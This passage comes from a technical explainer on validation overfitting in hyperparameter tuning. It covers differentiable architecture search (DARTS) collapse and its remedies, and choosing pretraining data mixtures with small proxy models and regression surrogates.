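The search can also run as usual, with a more cautious choice of the final configuration. One option is to choose the configuration with the best posterior mean (the surrogate's prediction given all the results) instead of the best observed score. A configuration that scored 93% among neighbours at 92.5% would then rank above one that scored 94% while its close neighbours scored around 90%.

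Lévesque tested this in a 2018 doctoral thesis at Université Laval, tuning support vector machines on 118 datasets. Schneider and colleagues report that reshuffling improved performance on new data, especially with holdout, and that selection by posterior mean could improve it further. The two methods fit together because a surrogate's averaging over neighbours needs independent errors, which reshuffled holdout roughly provides. The large factorial experiment did not test this combination, because the HEBO and SMAC3 runs described above did not use posterior-mean selection.

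Lévesque found that holding back a second validation set just for the final choice made results worse, because it leaves less data for the search. In 1997, Ng proposed choosing a configuration somewhat below the top of the validation ranking, with the distance depending on how many candidates the data can support. Schneider and colleagues report that this method did well on noisy synthetic data, was often too conservative when noise was low, and suits only random search.

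### Evidence from public competitions

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, offers a natural test, on a much larger scale, of whether reusing the same examples causes overfitting. Participants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public test set, while the final ranking uses data they have not seen. A 2019 meta-analysis by Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting, although in theory the reuse could have made public scores differ greatly from final ones. Schröder and colleagues mention similar findings for the image benchmarks MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers have reused for years.

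These results weigh against any claim that reusing a validation set usually ruins it, but they do not contradict the findings on small datasets. With 10,000 test examples, the size of CIFAR-10's test set, the standard error of a 90% accuracy is 0.3 points, compared with 3 points for the 100 validation examples in the smallest factorial runs, so luck can inflate the best score much less. Human competitors may also adapt to a score less systematically than an optimiser that refits its surrogate after every trial, although none of these studies tests that directly.

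Where performance in the competitions did drop on new data, Roelofs and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to distribution shift, meaning the new data differed in kind from the old. This is an error of specification, which neither repeated cross-validation nor reshuffled splits would reduce.

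## Architecture search through a shared network

Neural architecture search tunes the structure of a network, such as which operation connects one layer to the next. The direct method trains every candidate separately and compares validation scores. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) report in *DARTS* that finding a state-of-the-art image classifier took 2,000 GPU-days with reinforcement learning or 3,150 with an evolutionary search. Their method, differentiable architecture search (DARTS), trains one large network that contains all the candidates and derives an architecture from it. This cut the search to a few GPU-days, and the resulting architecture reached a test error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10.

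The shared network takes the place of the surrogate, since the search uses it to judge architectures that have not been trained separately. Unlike a surrogate, it is not fitted to finished runs.

### How DARTS chooses an architecture

A DARTS network stacks copies of a small building block, the cell. Nodes in the cell hold intermediate results, and each edge between two nodes carries an operation. The candidates include convolutions, which apply learned filters, and the skip connection, which copies its input unchanged and has no weights to learn. Gradient descent cannot make a discrete choice between them, so DARTS runs all the candidates on every edge and adds up their outputs:

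output(x) = Σ p_o · o(x), with p_o = exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α_o′)

The mixing weights p_o are positive and sum to one. Three operations with α values of 1.0, 0.5 and 0 get mixing weights of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

The search alternates between adjusting the network's ordinary weights w to lower the loss on training data and adjusting α to lower the loss on validation data. Ideally, α would minimise L_val(w*(α), α), where w*(α) are the weights that full training would reach with that mixture. Training to the end after every change in α would take too long, so Liu and colleagues approximate w* with a single training step.

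When the search ends, DARTS keeps the operations with the largest mixing weights. It then builds a larger network from the chosen cell and trains it from scratch. The method therefore assumes that an operation with a large weight in the mixture will still be good once the other operations are removed.

### The loss falls while the architectures get worse

Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) tested that assumption on reduced search spaces in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*. S1 gives each edge a choice between the two operations that earlier DARTS runs had weighted most heavily. S2 offers a convolution or a skip connection, and S3 adds an operation that outputs zeros. These three spaces are subsets of the original, so they should be easier to search. S4 offers a convolution or an operation that replaces its input with random noise, which any reasonable search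 should reject.

DARTS filled most edges with skip connections in S1 to S3, and in S4 it chose noise for five of eight operations. Random search with shared weights, which learns no mixing weights, found better architectures than DARTS on all three image datasets in S1 to S3, but on none of them in S4.

A fifth space, S5, contains only 81 architectures, and Zela and colleagues trained every one of them, so they knew the best possible result. DARTS came close to it, but from around epoch 40 the architectures it selected got worse, even though the shared network's validation error had only levelled off. In S1 to S4, the team extracted an architecture every five epochs and retrained it. The test error of these architectures also rose late in the search, while the shared network's validation error was still falling.

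### Why skip connections look good inside the mixture

*Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to the edges of a cell all estimating the same thing. In networks with skip connections, successive layers tend to refine one shared estimate instead of each computing something new. Swapping two random edges in every cell of a trained DARTS network lowered its accuracy only from 88.4% to 81.1%. A similar swap in VGG, which has no skip connections, lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 9.8%, about chance for ten classes.

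Suppose, then, that every edge estimates the same ideal result m*. On an edge with two candidates, the skip connection offers the input x as its estimate and the convolution offers c(x). If their errors are uncorrelated, the mixture with the smallest error variance has

p_skip = Var(c(x) − m*) / [Var(c(x) − m*) + Var(x − m*)]

This is the usual rule for averaging two measurements, which gives more weight to the more accurate one. If the convolution's error variance is 3 and the input's is 1, the skip connection gets a weight of 0.75. The input is usually more accurate because it is the combined output of an earlier edge, while c(x) comes from a single operation. As the shared network improves, its inputs move closer to m* and the skip connections gain weight. Wang and colleagues observed this effect, with the gap between skip connections and convolutions widening as validation accuracy rose.

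Extraction then removes the convolutions that made the skip connections useful. The input they copied was accurate because convolutions elsewhere in the mixture had refined it. An edge that keeps only a skip connection passes its input on unchanged, so when most edges do this, the final network has few layers that compute anything.

The derivation describes an idealised cell, and the seven-point loss after swapping shows that the edges are not fully interchangeable. *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) puts more emphasis on the start of the search, when skip connections already work and convolutions are still untrained, giving skip connections an early lead that is hard to overturn. Both effects may contribute, but an early lead alone does not explain why DARTS found a good architecture in S5 and then lost it.

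### Curvature as a warning signal

Zela and colleagues found a signal that does not require retraining. The Hessian of the validation loss with respect to α is the matrix of its second derivatives, and its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. Near a minimum, changing α by a small step δ raises the loss by about

½ · δᵀHδ ≤ ½ · λ_max · ‖δ‖²

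Extraction is a change of this kind, because it replaces the mixture on each edge with a single operation. The change is too large for the formula to be accurate, but the formula suggests that extraction does more damage at a sharp minimum than at a flat one. In the experiments, accuracy never dropped much at extraction when curvature was low.

Across 24 architectures from S1, the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, had a correlation of 0.867 with CIFAR-10 test error. Part of this probably reflects differences in regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting), because the sample pools searches with weak and strong regularisation. Among the three S1 searches that the appendix lists without extra regularisation, the one with the highest λ_max had the best test accuracy. λ_max is therefore more convincing as a warning that a search is deteriorating than as a way to rank finished searches. It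 also doesn't fully explain the test errors, because these come from networks retrained from scratch, which no longer suffer from the drop at extraction. The shortage of convolutions in those networks is the more direct reason for their poor results.

The stopping rule averages λ_max over five epochs and ends the search once this average has grown by more than a third in five epochs. It then returns the architecture from before the increase. The usual rule of stopping training when validation performance gets worse cannot work here because the search itself minimises the validation loss.

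Early stopping lowered the average test error in all twelve combinations. The largest drop was in S1 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, from 9.88% to 2.80%. In S3 on CIFAR-10, the error fell only from 4.12% to 3.71%, which is less than the spread between repeated searches.

### How well shared scores predict separate training

Rank correlation measures how well two scores agree on the order of the candidates, from 1 for perfect agreement to 0 for no relation. *To Share or Not To Share* (Pourchot, Ducarouge and Sigaud, 2020) measured it in seven search spaces drawn from NASBench-101, a database of results for 423,000 separately trained architectures. Each training step of the paper's shared networks activates one randomly drawn architecture, instead of a mixture as in DARTS.

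When Pourchot and colleagues used the shared weights unchanged, the correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.34. The correlations rose to between 0.46 and 0.71 when they recomputed the batch-normalisation statistics (the averages a network uses to rescale its intermediate results) for each architecture, which takes only four small batches of data. They suspect that earlier studies with poor correlations skipped this step. According to them, one of those studies, *NAS-Bench-1Shot1* (2020), found little or no correlation for most variants of DARTS.

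A decent rank correlation did not guarantee a useful search. In a space with a correlation of 0.64, the shared network's top choice was 0.68 percentage points further from the best architecture than what random search found in the same time. In the full space, where the correlation was 0.56, the top choice was 0.88 points closer than random search's. Rank correlation covers all the architectures, but a search uses only the top of the ranking. In the first space, the shared network overrated architectures with a particular convolution on the first node, so these crowded the top of the ranking even though they were poor on average. In another space, it overrated architectures with a residual connection from input to output, but these happened to be good, so the search beat random search by 1.37 points.

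### Why more validation data would not help

Zela and colleagues describe the collapse of DARTS as overfitting to the validation set. If this were sampling error of the kind that affects small classifiers, a larger validation set would reduce it. They never varied the size of the set, so their experiments cannot test this, but most of the other evidence points to a systematic error. The variances that favor skip connections would still favor them with unlimited data. More validation examples would only give a more precise measure of the loss of the mixture, which is not the network the developers will use.

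Sampling errors change from one dataset to the next, but *How Does Supernet Help in Neural Architecture Search?* (2020) found that the bias from weight sharing stayed consistent across datasets, hyperparameters and training tricks. The shared networks in that study favored large models, and some rankings followed model size more closely than performance. DARTS instead favors operations with no weights, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on how the shared network is built and trained.

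Developers can detect the error by separately training a sample of architectures from the whole ranking. Training only the winner is not enough. *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS* (2021) points out that even if the shared network ranks architectures at random, one of several search settings will still produce the best final network and look like an improvement.

### What the fixes achieved

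Wang and colleagues kept the shared network from DARTS but changed how the method selects an architecture from it. For each edge, their rule removes one operation at a time and measures how much the validation accuracy falls. It keeps the operation whose removal lowers accuracy the most, then trains the network for a few more epochs before moving to the next edge. On the original search space, this lowered the average CIFAR-10 test error from 3.00% to 2.61%, and the search took 0.8 GPU-days instead of 0.4.

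The learned mixing weights were largely unnecessary. On NAS-Bench-201, another standard search space, plain DARTS had a test error of 45.7%, and the removal rule lowered it to 11.9%. Applying the same rule with all the mixing weights fixed at equal values lowered it further, to 6.2%. Much of the collapse therefore comes from how DARTS selects operations, since the same shared network and validation data can yield a much better architecture.

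Zela and colleagues instead strengthened the regularisation during the search. In S4, the strongest setting of one such technique lowered the shared network's validation accuracy from about 86.5% to 74.5%, but raised the test accuracy of the retrained architectures from 93.1% to 96.5%. Some of the drop is a direct effect of the regularisation, but choosing the setting by the shared network's accuracy would still have selected the worst of the four. Their recommended method, RobustDARTS, avoids this by running four searches with different regularisation strengths, briefly retraining the resulting architectures and keeping the one with the best validation result.

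The table gives CIFAR-10 test errors in percent.

| Space | Random search with shared weights | DARTS | Early stopping | RobustDARTS | Removal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 3.23 | 3.84 | 3.01 | 2.78 | 3.50 |
| S2 | 3.66 | 4.85 | 3.26 | 3.31 | 2.79 |
| S3 | 2.95 | 3.34 | 2.74 | 2.51 | 2.49 |
| S4 | 8.07 | 7.20 | 3.71 | 3.56 | 2.64 |

All three fixes improve on DARTS in every row. The fixes are harder to compare with one another, because the removal rule comes from a separate study and Zela and colleagues retrained some architectures at a reduced size. In the original search space, RobustDARTS did no better than DARTS on CIFAR-10, for which DARTS had been developed, but it lowered the error on CIFAR-100 from 20.6% to 18.0%.

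Another approach is to have fewer architectures share each set of weights. Shared weights are a compromise between the architectures that use them, so *Few-shot Neural Architecture Search* (2020) splits the shared network into several smaller ones. With three networks, the search found architectures with a test error below 7% in about 10 epochs, while a DARTS variant with a single network took nearly 30.

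### Work since 2025

The problem persists in recent work. In *MIDAS* (2026), plain DARTS collapsed into skip connections during a search that the researchers had lengthened to 100 epochs to expose the instability. Their version, in which the mixing weights depend on the input, stayed stable. *Neural Architecture Search for Traffic Prediction* (2026), a survey, still lists the compromise between architectures as a known limitation of weight sharing.

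It is also unclear how far the fixes generalise. Jha, Moradian and colleagues (2025), in *confopt*, compared DARTS with six later variants on nine benchmarks derived from the original search space, and no method led on all of them. Plain DARTS had the lowest mean accuracy on one benchmark with wide networks, at 83.5% against 88.4% for the best variant. It had the highest on one with deep networks, at 81.4%, though three variants were within a point of it. SmoothDARTS, which adds random perturbations to α to make the search more robust, came last on that benchmark with 75.0%. Jha and colleagues warn that the field relies too heavily on the original DARTS benchmark, where reported improvements are often within the margin of noise, and that new methods may overfit to its difficulties. Researchers who select methods by their scores on that benchmark would then be making the same mistake in choosing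 methods that the search makes in choosing architectures.

A shared network's scores can still prove informative when researchers check them. *Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records* (2026) tested 150 transformer architectures per task, with inherited weights and with independent training, before using the shared scores to guide a search. The shared scores ranked the architectures informatively, though the quality of the ranking varied by task. This check requires the separate training runs that weight sharing is meant to avoid, so it is worthwhile only when the search covers many more architectures than the sample.

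## Choosing pretraining data with small trial models

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The corpus combines domains such as web pages, code and encyclopaedia articles, and developers have to choose the data mixture, which is the share of training tokens (the word fragments a model reads) that comes from each domain. These shares are hyperparameters, but a lab usually trains its largest model only once. Developers therefore train small proxy models on many mixtures and use the results to choose the mixture for the large one. Each proxy model has its own weights, which avoids the bias from weight sharing. However, a mixture that suits a small model may not suit a large one.

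### From trial runs to a mixture

In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure that many current methods share. They studied it while building Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

1. Draw K mixtures at random.
2. Train a proxy model on each mixture and measure its loss.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the loss from the mixture.
4. Find the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.
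5. Train the large model on that mixture.

The regression is the surrogate, and the proxy models supply its data. A well-known version is RegMix, which Liu, Zheng and others published in 2024. According to Chen and colleagues, RegMix trains 512 proxy models of 1 million parameters on mixtures of 17 domains, fits an ensemble of decision trees to the results, and searches a large random sample of mixtures for the lowest prediction. Olmix uses proxy models of 30 million parameters, trains each on 3 billion tokens, and fits a separate log-linear regression for each of 52 tasks:

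f(p) = c + exp(A · p)

Here p lists the domains' shares, A has one coefficient per domain, and c is the loss that no mixture can remove. Each task's score is the model's bits per byte on the correct answer.

RegMix and Olmix both choose a mixture by its predicted performance and then train a much larger model on it. This works only if the regression predicts accurately for that mixture at the small scale, even though no proxy model has trained on it, and if the mixture is still good at the large scale.

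The quality of the regression depends first on the number of runs. A log-linear regression over m domains has m + 1 unknowns, so it needs at least m + 1 runs. Chen and colleagues tried one to five times that number for 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. The error of the resulting mixture depended on the multiple and hardly at all on m, and it was close to zero when the multiple was three or more. Their rule is therefore to train at least 3(m + 1) proxy models, or 75 for 24 domains. They measured the error against the best mixture found in the same experiments, so an error near zero doesn't rule out a better mixture that none of the searches came near.

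The best regression also changes with the number of runs. With 25 runs, a power-law formula predicted unseen mixtures best. With 75 or more, the log-linear form predicted best, and the decision trees that RegMix uses still fitted poorly with 118 runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier papers each recommended a different regression.

### An optimum that no run covered

Suppose a developer has three domains (web text, code and books) and trains four proxy models, the minimum for a log-linear fit.

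| Web | Code | Books | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 3.350 |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 3.405 |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 3.062 |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 2.942 |

The regression fits these results exactly with c = 2.0 and coefficients of 0.4 for web text, 0.6 for code and −0.8 for books. Its predicted loss is lowest at 100% books, where it is 2 + exp(−0.8) = 2.449. That would be a large improvement on the best run, but no run had more than 40% books.

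Now suppose that a mixture with more than 40% books gives the proxy model too little of the web text and code that the validation set also contains, and that this adds 4(b − 0.4)² to its loss, where b is the share of books. Training on books alone then gives a loss of 3.889, worse than any of the four runs. The best mixture is actually about 52% books and 48% web text, with a loss of 2.857. Testing the regression on more mixtures with at most 40% books would not reveal the problem, because its predictions are perfect in that range.

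A log-linear regression for a single score always has its minimum at a corner, whatever its coefficients. The exponential rises with A · p, a weighted average of the coefficients, which is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest one. A sum of such regressions for several tasks can have its minimum inside the space, because the smallest coefficient can belong to a different domain for each task. This may be one reason why fitting each task separately worked better for Chen and colleagues than fitting the average. The resulting models with 1 billion parameters scored 0.765 bits per byte with separate fits and 0.774 with the average.

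In *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that some of their optimised mixtures gave certain domains no weight. They blended in 1% of a uniform mixture before training the large model.

Olmix instead adds a penalty to the predicted loss, λ · Σ p_j ln(p_j / q_j), where p is the candidate mixture and q is the natural mixture, in which each domain's share matches its size. The penalty is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away from q. In Chen and colleagues' tests on models with 1 billion parameters, the best result came from the stronger of two penalties, λ = 0.05, even though it made the predicted loss worse. They blame noise in both the regression and the transfer to the larger model, but the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

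The right strength, λ, depends on the problem. If the natural mixture in the example is 70% web text, 20% code and 10% books, λ = 0.05 still gives more than 99.9% books. With λ = 0.5, the optimum moves to about 48% books, 43% web text and 9% code, and the actual loss is about 2.88.

A limit on repetition can also keep the search near its data. Olmix caps each domain's share so that the final run repeats no text more than a set number of times. If the final run uses as many tokens as the whole corpus holds, and books are 10% of the corpus, a limit of four repetitions caps books at 40%. The regression's best mixture is then 60% web text and 40% books, with an actual loss of 2.923. Chen and colleagues got better results when they applied the cap only to the final choice of mixture, not to the trial mixtures. Restricting the trials as well worsened the final score from 0.765 to 0.786 bits per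 byte, probably because the trials then covered less of the range of possible mixtures.

### How small a proxy model can be

Chen and colleagues tested whether small proxy models predict the results of larger ones by training proxies and 1-billion-parameter models on the same data mixtures. When the proxies had at least 15 million parameters, the rank correlation between their results and those of the large models was about 0.89 or higher. With 1 million parameters it was only 0.73, which they consider too unreliable for choosing a mixture. This finding may be consistent with RegMix despite the apparent contradiction, because they inspected RegMix's public code and found that its "1M" model has closer to 15 million parameters.

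Belenki and colleagues found that how large the trial models must be depends on which loss the developer wants to predict. They trained models of several sizes on the same 55 mixtures of SlimPajama, a corpus with seven domains, and checked how well the trial models predicted which of two mixtures would give a lower loss in a model with 510 million parameters. For the loss on web text from Common Crawl, trial models of every size did well, as RegMix had reported. In a harder test, the trial models had to order the two mixtures correctly on three averages at once: the loss on the seven training domains, the loss on examples from question-answering tasks, and the two combined. Models with 70 million parameters were substantially less accurate on this test, as were models trained for fewer than 6,000 steps. Belenki and colleagues chose trial models with 280 million parameters, trained for 10,000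 steps.

Vocabulary size may partly explain why 70 million parameters were too few in one study and 15 million were enough in the other. Belenki and colleagues used a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so most of the parameters in their smallest model are in a table that stores a vector for each token, and only 2.6 million are outside it. Their 280-million-parameter model has 85 million outside the table. A minimum size from one study is therefore a poor guide to the size needed in another with a different vocabulary.

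Most of the target models in these studies have 1 billion parameters or fewer. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, that evidence for transfer across model scales is still limited.

### Rankings that change with the learning rate

A further difficulty is that proxy models need training settings of their own. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, point out that data teams usually train every proxy model with the same settings, in the name of a fair comparison. A separate team then tunes the settings of the large model for the dataset that won. They argue that the comparison should therefore be between datasets at their best:

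choose the dataset D that minimises min over λ of L(D, λ)

where λ now stands for the training settings and L for the large model's validation loss.

The researchers compared 23 data recipes. Ten were versions of the Pile, an open corpus with many domains, with different shares or with one domain left out. Three were the established web corpora C4, DCLM and RefinedWeb. Six mixed more and less Wikipedia-like text in different proportions, and four were versions of DCLM with stricter filtering of repeated text. The proxy models were GPT2-125M and two other small models. The targets were GPT2-Large, with 774 million parameters, and Pythia-1B, with about 1 billion. For each recipe, the researchers tuned the target's learning rate, batch size and weight decay over a grid of 72 combinations. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

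In one comparison, GPT2-125M was trained on DCLM and on a more strictly filtered version of it, at two learning rates that practitioners might both consider normal. DCLM gave better validation loss and a better average score on five benchmarks at the lower rate, but the filtered version was better on both at the slightly higher rate. Each result was an average over three random seeds.

The ranking of the six blends within one family of mixtures also depended on the learning rate. The best rate rose with the share of Wikipedia-like text. At a rate of 0.003, a blend with 70% of such text looked best, but once Wang and colleagues tuned each blend separately, its loss was more than 0.05 higher than the 50% blend's. A regression fitted to results at 0.003 would have produced the wrong ranking, however many runs it used. Wang and colleagues did not test fitted regressions, but they note that RegMix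 and similar methods train all their proxy models with fixed settings and so have the same weakness.

### One gradient step

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with a single step of gradient descent. Let η be the learning rate, g the gradient of the training loss, v the gradient of the validation loss and H the Hessian of the validation loss, here with respect to the weights. The step moves the weights by −ηg, and a second-order Taylor expansion gives

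change in validation loss ≈ −η · a + ½ · η² · b, with a = v · g and b = gᵀHg

The number a measures how well the training data push the weights in the direction that lowers the validation loss. The number b measures how much curvature the step meets. Dataset 1 does better than dataset 2 when

η · (a₁ − a₂) > ½ · η² · (b₁ − b₂)

If dataset 1 has both better alignment and higher curvature, it outperforms dataset 2 only when η is below 2(a₁ − a₂) / (b₁ − b₂).

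If dataset 1 has a₁ = 1.0 and b₁ = 1,000, and dataset 2 has a₂ = 0.9 and b₂ = 600, their ranking reverses at a learning rate of η = 0.0005, with no change to the data. At η = 0.0003, dataset 1 lowers the loss by 0.000255 and dataset 2 by 0.000243. At η = 0.0007, dataset 1 lowers it by 0.000455 and dataset 2 by 0.000483.

### A very small learning rate

As η shrinks, the η² term shrinks faster than the other term, until only the alignment a matters. Wang and colleagues therefore propose training proxy models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual. The final model would learn far too slowly at such a rate, but the proxy models only have to rank the datasets.

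With GPT2-Large as the target, the usual learning rates gave rank correlations below 0.75, while rates below 0.0001 gave more than 0.92 for all three types of proxy model. At the usual rates, picking the top few recipes could also raise validation loss by more than 0.25 compared with the best recipe. For GPT2-125M and Pythia-1B, the correlation across the 23 recipes rose above 0.95 when the proxy's learning rate fell from 0.0003 to a very small value. The paper's introduction gives that value as 10⁻⁵, but the figure caption gives 10⁻⁶. It is unclear which is the misprint, but the difference matters little in practice because the recommended range is 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵.

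The one-step expansion explains the reversals better than it explains why the remedy works. If a developer tunes the learning rate for each dataset, the best value for a single step is η = a / b, which lowers the loss by a² / (2b). In the example, the loss falls by 0.0005 for dataset 1 and 0.000675 for dataset 2, so dataset 2 is better when tuned, even though dataset 1 is better at a very small learning rate. The remedy works only if datasets differ more in alignment than in curvature, or if alignment and curvature vary together.

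Wang and colleagues prove a result for random-feature models, which are networks with one random, fixed layer and one trained layer. If such a network is wide enough and trains for long enough, training it at a small learning rate ranks two datasets by the best loss each could achieve. The proof assumes that every training set covers all possible inputs, but a corpus without any code does not. It also assumes enough steps to get close to the optimum, and a language model trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ probably stops well short of it. The evidence for the remedy therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

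One of these supports the proposed mechanism directly. Wang and colleagues added up the alignment a over the first 2,000 steps of each proxy run. This sum correlated at about 0.88 with the tuned target's results even at higher learning rates, where the correlation for the proxy's own loss fell below 0.4.

Their analysis also shows where the method runs out. To keep the order of every pair of datasets, the learning rate must be well below

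Δa / [λ_max · (G² + σ² / B)]

where Δa is the smallest difference in alignment between any two datasets, λ_max the largest eigenvalue of H, G the largest gradient norm, σ² the gradient noise and B the batch size. As two datasets become more alike, the required rate goes to zero, but below about 10⁻⁷ the updates start to disappear in rounding errors. A search that concentrates on similar mixtures near its optimum will therefore produce pairs that no usable rate can separate. The mistake costs little if their tuned losses are nearly equal too.

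The design of Chen and colleagues' study helps explain why they got correlations near 0.9 with ordinary learning rates. They trained all their target models with the same settings, so they never tested whether the ranking holds when each model is tuned separately. Their mixtures also came from one web corpus divided by topic, and may have differed less in their best learning rate than Wang and colleagues' recipes. The Olmix result is somewhat reassuring for a developer who will use fixed settings for the large model, but one who plans to retune should either tune the proxy models too or train them with the small learning rate.

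### One proxy model for each domain

Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025), in *MixMin*, avoid the random mixtures altogether. They train one cheap model on each domain and look for the weighted average of these models' predictions that does best on examples of the target task:

minimise over w: average of loss(Σ w_j · f_j(x), y)

Here f_j(x) is the prediction of the model for domain j, and the weights w_j are positive and sum to one. The optimal weights become the data mixture. The problem is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The method requires one training run per domain.

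The justification is that for common losses, such as cross-entropy, the ideal predictor for a mixture of text sources is the same mixture of the ideal predictors for each source. Real proxy models are far from ideal. Thudi and colleagues found that the averaged models could predict much worse than a new model trained on the chosen mixture, but the mixture was still good. They leave the explanation to future work.

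In tests on SlimPajama, MixMin found a data mixture using 1% of the compute used to train a model with 160 million parameters. The mixture also lowered the loss of a model with 410 million parameters on four target datasets by 1% to 5% compared with baselines. When the proxy models were given less compute, MixMin's results held steady, while those of RegMix and random search got worse.

Belenki and colleagues arrived at the same averaging and added the averaged models' predicted losses to a regression's inputs, alongside the domain shares. With 25 proxy runs, this raised the rank correlation on unseen mixtures from 0.65 to 0.95 for a linear regression and from 0.81 to 0.95 for decision trees. The averaged models also ranked mixtures well by themselves, with a correlation of 0.91 for the average loss on the training domains. But they predicted that loss poorly, with a squared error more than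 twice that of always guessing the mean.

These methods deal with the corner problem by training models on single domains. Each of these models is a run at a corner of the mixture space, so the developer can measure the loss there directly. In the three-domain example, training a model only on books would have revealed the loss of 3.889 before anyone relied on the regression. The uncertainty is now in the middle of the space, where averaging predictions only approximates training on mixed data.

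### Using the surrogate's uncertainty

RegMix and Olmix choose all their trial mixtures before they fit the regression. Wen, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *MixAtlas*, choose them one at a time instead, with a Gaussian process as the surrogate. Their setting is midtraining, a stage after pretraining, for models that handle images and text. The next mixture to try is the one with the highest

μ(p) + κ · s(p)

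where μ is the predicted benchmark score, s its standard deviation and κ a constant that sets how much uncertainty counts. Like expected improvement, this rule favors uncertain mixtures that might score well. At the end the search returns the incumbent, not the mixture with the best predicted score.

When the surrogate predicts losses instead of scores, the rule subtracts κ times the standard deviation from each prediction and selects the mixture with the lowest result. After the four runs in the example, a Gaussian process might predict a loss of 2.90 for pure books, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and 2.85 for equal parts of books and web text, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With κ = 2 the results are 1.70 and 2.65, so the search tries pure books and measures a loss of 3.889. The surrogate then predicts a high loss for mixtures close to pure books, and the search tries the equal mixture,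 which has a loss of 2.859. The wrong guess about books used up one proxy run, whereas the regression without follow-up would have applied that guess to the large model.

Wen and colleagues tested this with proxy models of 0.5 billion parameters and target models of 7 billion. In one search, they used 50 proxy runs to choose a mixture of five kinds of training task, such as captioning and reading text in images. On Qwen2-7B, the mixture chosen by MixAtlas averaged 50.7 over ten benchmarks, against 46.5 for an adapted version of RegMix with the same number of runs and 46.7 for a uniform mixture. The MixAtlas mixture also transferred to the newer Qwen2.5-7B, where it averaged 54.3, against 52.5 for RegMix.

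It is unclear how much of this comes from the uncertainty, because the two methods differ both in the type of surrogate and in how they pick their runs. The search also seems to have optimised the same ten benchmarks used to report the results, so none of the scores tests the mixture on a benchmark it wasn't tuned for. In a second search, over ten kinds of image content, MixAtlas beat RegMix by 7 points on Qwen2-7B. However, MixAtlas's scores for Qwen2-7B on seven of the ten benchmarks are within 0.1 points of those for Qwen2.5-7B. Two different base models are unlikely to agree so closely, so these figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

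### What validation loss leaves out

Even if these methods work perfectly, they could choose the wrong mixture if validation loss is a poor guide to downstream ability. Belenki and colleagues measured how well different losses predict accuracy on ten downstream tasks, such as answering trivia questions and completing sentences, for models with 510 million parameters. The average loss on the seven training domains had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with average accuracy, where 1 would mean that lower loss always goes with higher accuracy. The correlation was 0.77 for loss on C4 web text and −0.34 for loss on GitHub code, so models that predicted code better tended to do worse on these tasks. Loss on examples from four other question-answering and reading tasks predicted accuracy best, with a correlation of 0.84.

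They then optimised mixtures for different losses and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each mixture. Perplexity in the table is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Loss that the search minimised | Perplexity on training domains | Accuracy on ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (natural mixture) | 8.45 | 37.0% |
| Average over training domains | 8.04 | 35.2% |
| Task examples | 10.44 | 38.2% |
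| Both combined | 9.26 | 38.3% |

The search that minimised the loss on the training domains found the mixture with the lowest perplexity in the study. That mixture also had the lowest accuracy, almost two points below the natural mixture, which needed no search. This is proxy exploitation through the error of specification. The surrogate ranked the mixtures well and the result transferred to the larger model, but the score measured the wrong thing. An average over all seven domains gives code and scientific papers the same weight as the other domains, and predicting them did not help with these tasks. A developer who wanted a coding assistant might have reached the opposite conclusion about the same mixtures.

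Xu and colleagues report similar gaps in their survey for methods that select individual documents. In one study, choosing documents by writing style gave the lowest perplexity but barely improved downstream results over choosing at random. In another, filtering with a quality classifier improved downstream accuracy without lowering the loss on the high-quality text that the classifier was trained to recognise.

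Training with Wang and colleagues' small learning rate ranks datasets largely by how closely they resemble the validation data, so it does not solve this problem and makes the choice of validation data more important. In their experiments it also improved the ranking on most downstream benchmarks, but the developer still has to decide which text or tasks the validation set should represent.

Adding task examples to the loss is the most direct improvement, provided the final tests use other tasks, as they did in Belenki and colleagues' work. They caution that a small set of tasks may not cover everything a language model needs, so they also tried the combined loss. An average can also hide a poor score on a single task. In Wen and colleagues' search over training tasks, the MixAtlas mixture had a higher average than the RegMix mixture on Qwen2.5-7B, but it scored 61.7 on MMBench, a broad test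 of visual reasoning, while RegMix scored 72.8.

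## Optimising against a surrogate that gets no new data

Developers who use RegMix or Olmix find out only after the expensive run whether the regression chose a good mixture. This is a case of a more general problem called offline model-based optimisation, in which developers train a surrogate once on a fixed dataset of past designs and their scores, then use it to search for a better design without testing any proposal along the way.

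Surrogate errors do less harm in ordinary tuning, because running an overrated configuration produces data that corrects the surrogate. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes the offline version as active learning with zero rounds. Offline methods therefore usually avoid uncertain designs, since a wrong guess produces no data to correct the surrogate.

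Most experiments in this field concern molecules, materials and robots, where a test means synthesising a protein or building a machine. Kim and colleagues know of few offline methods for hyperparameters. They suggest that this is because configurations are usually short lists of simple values, so neural networks built to capture complex patterns add little. A search over training settings should find the surrogate's errors in the same way, but the benchmark scores and the ranking of the remedies may not carry over.

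### A false peak beyond the data

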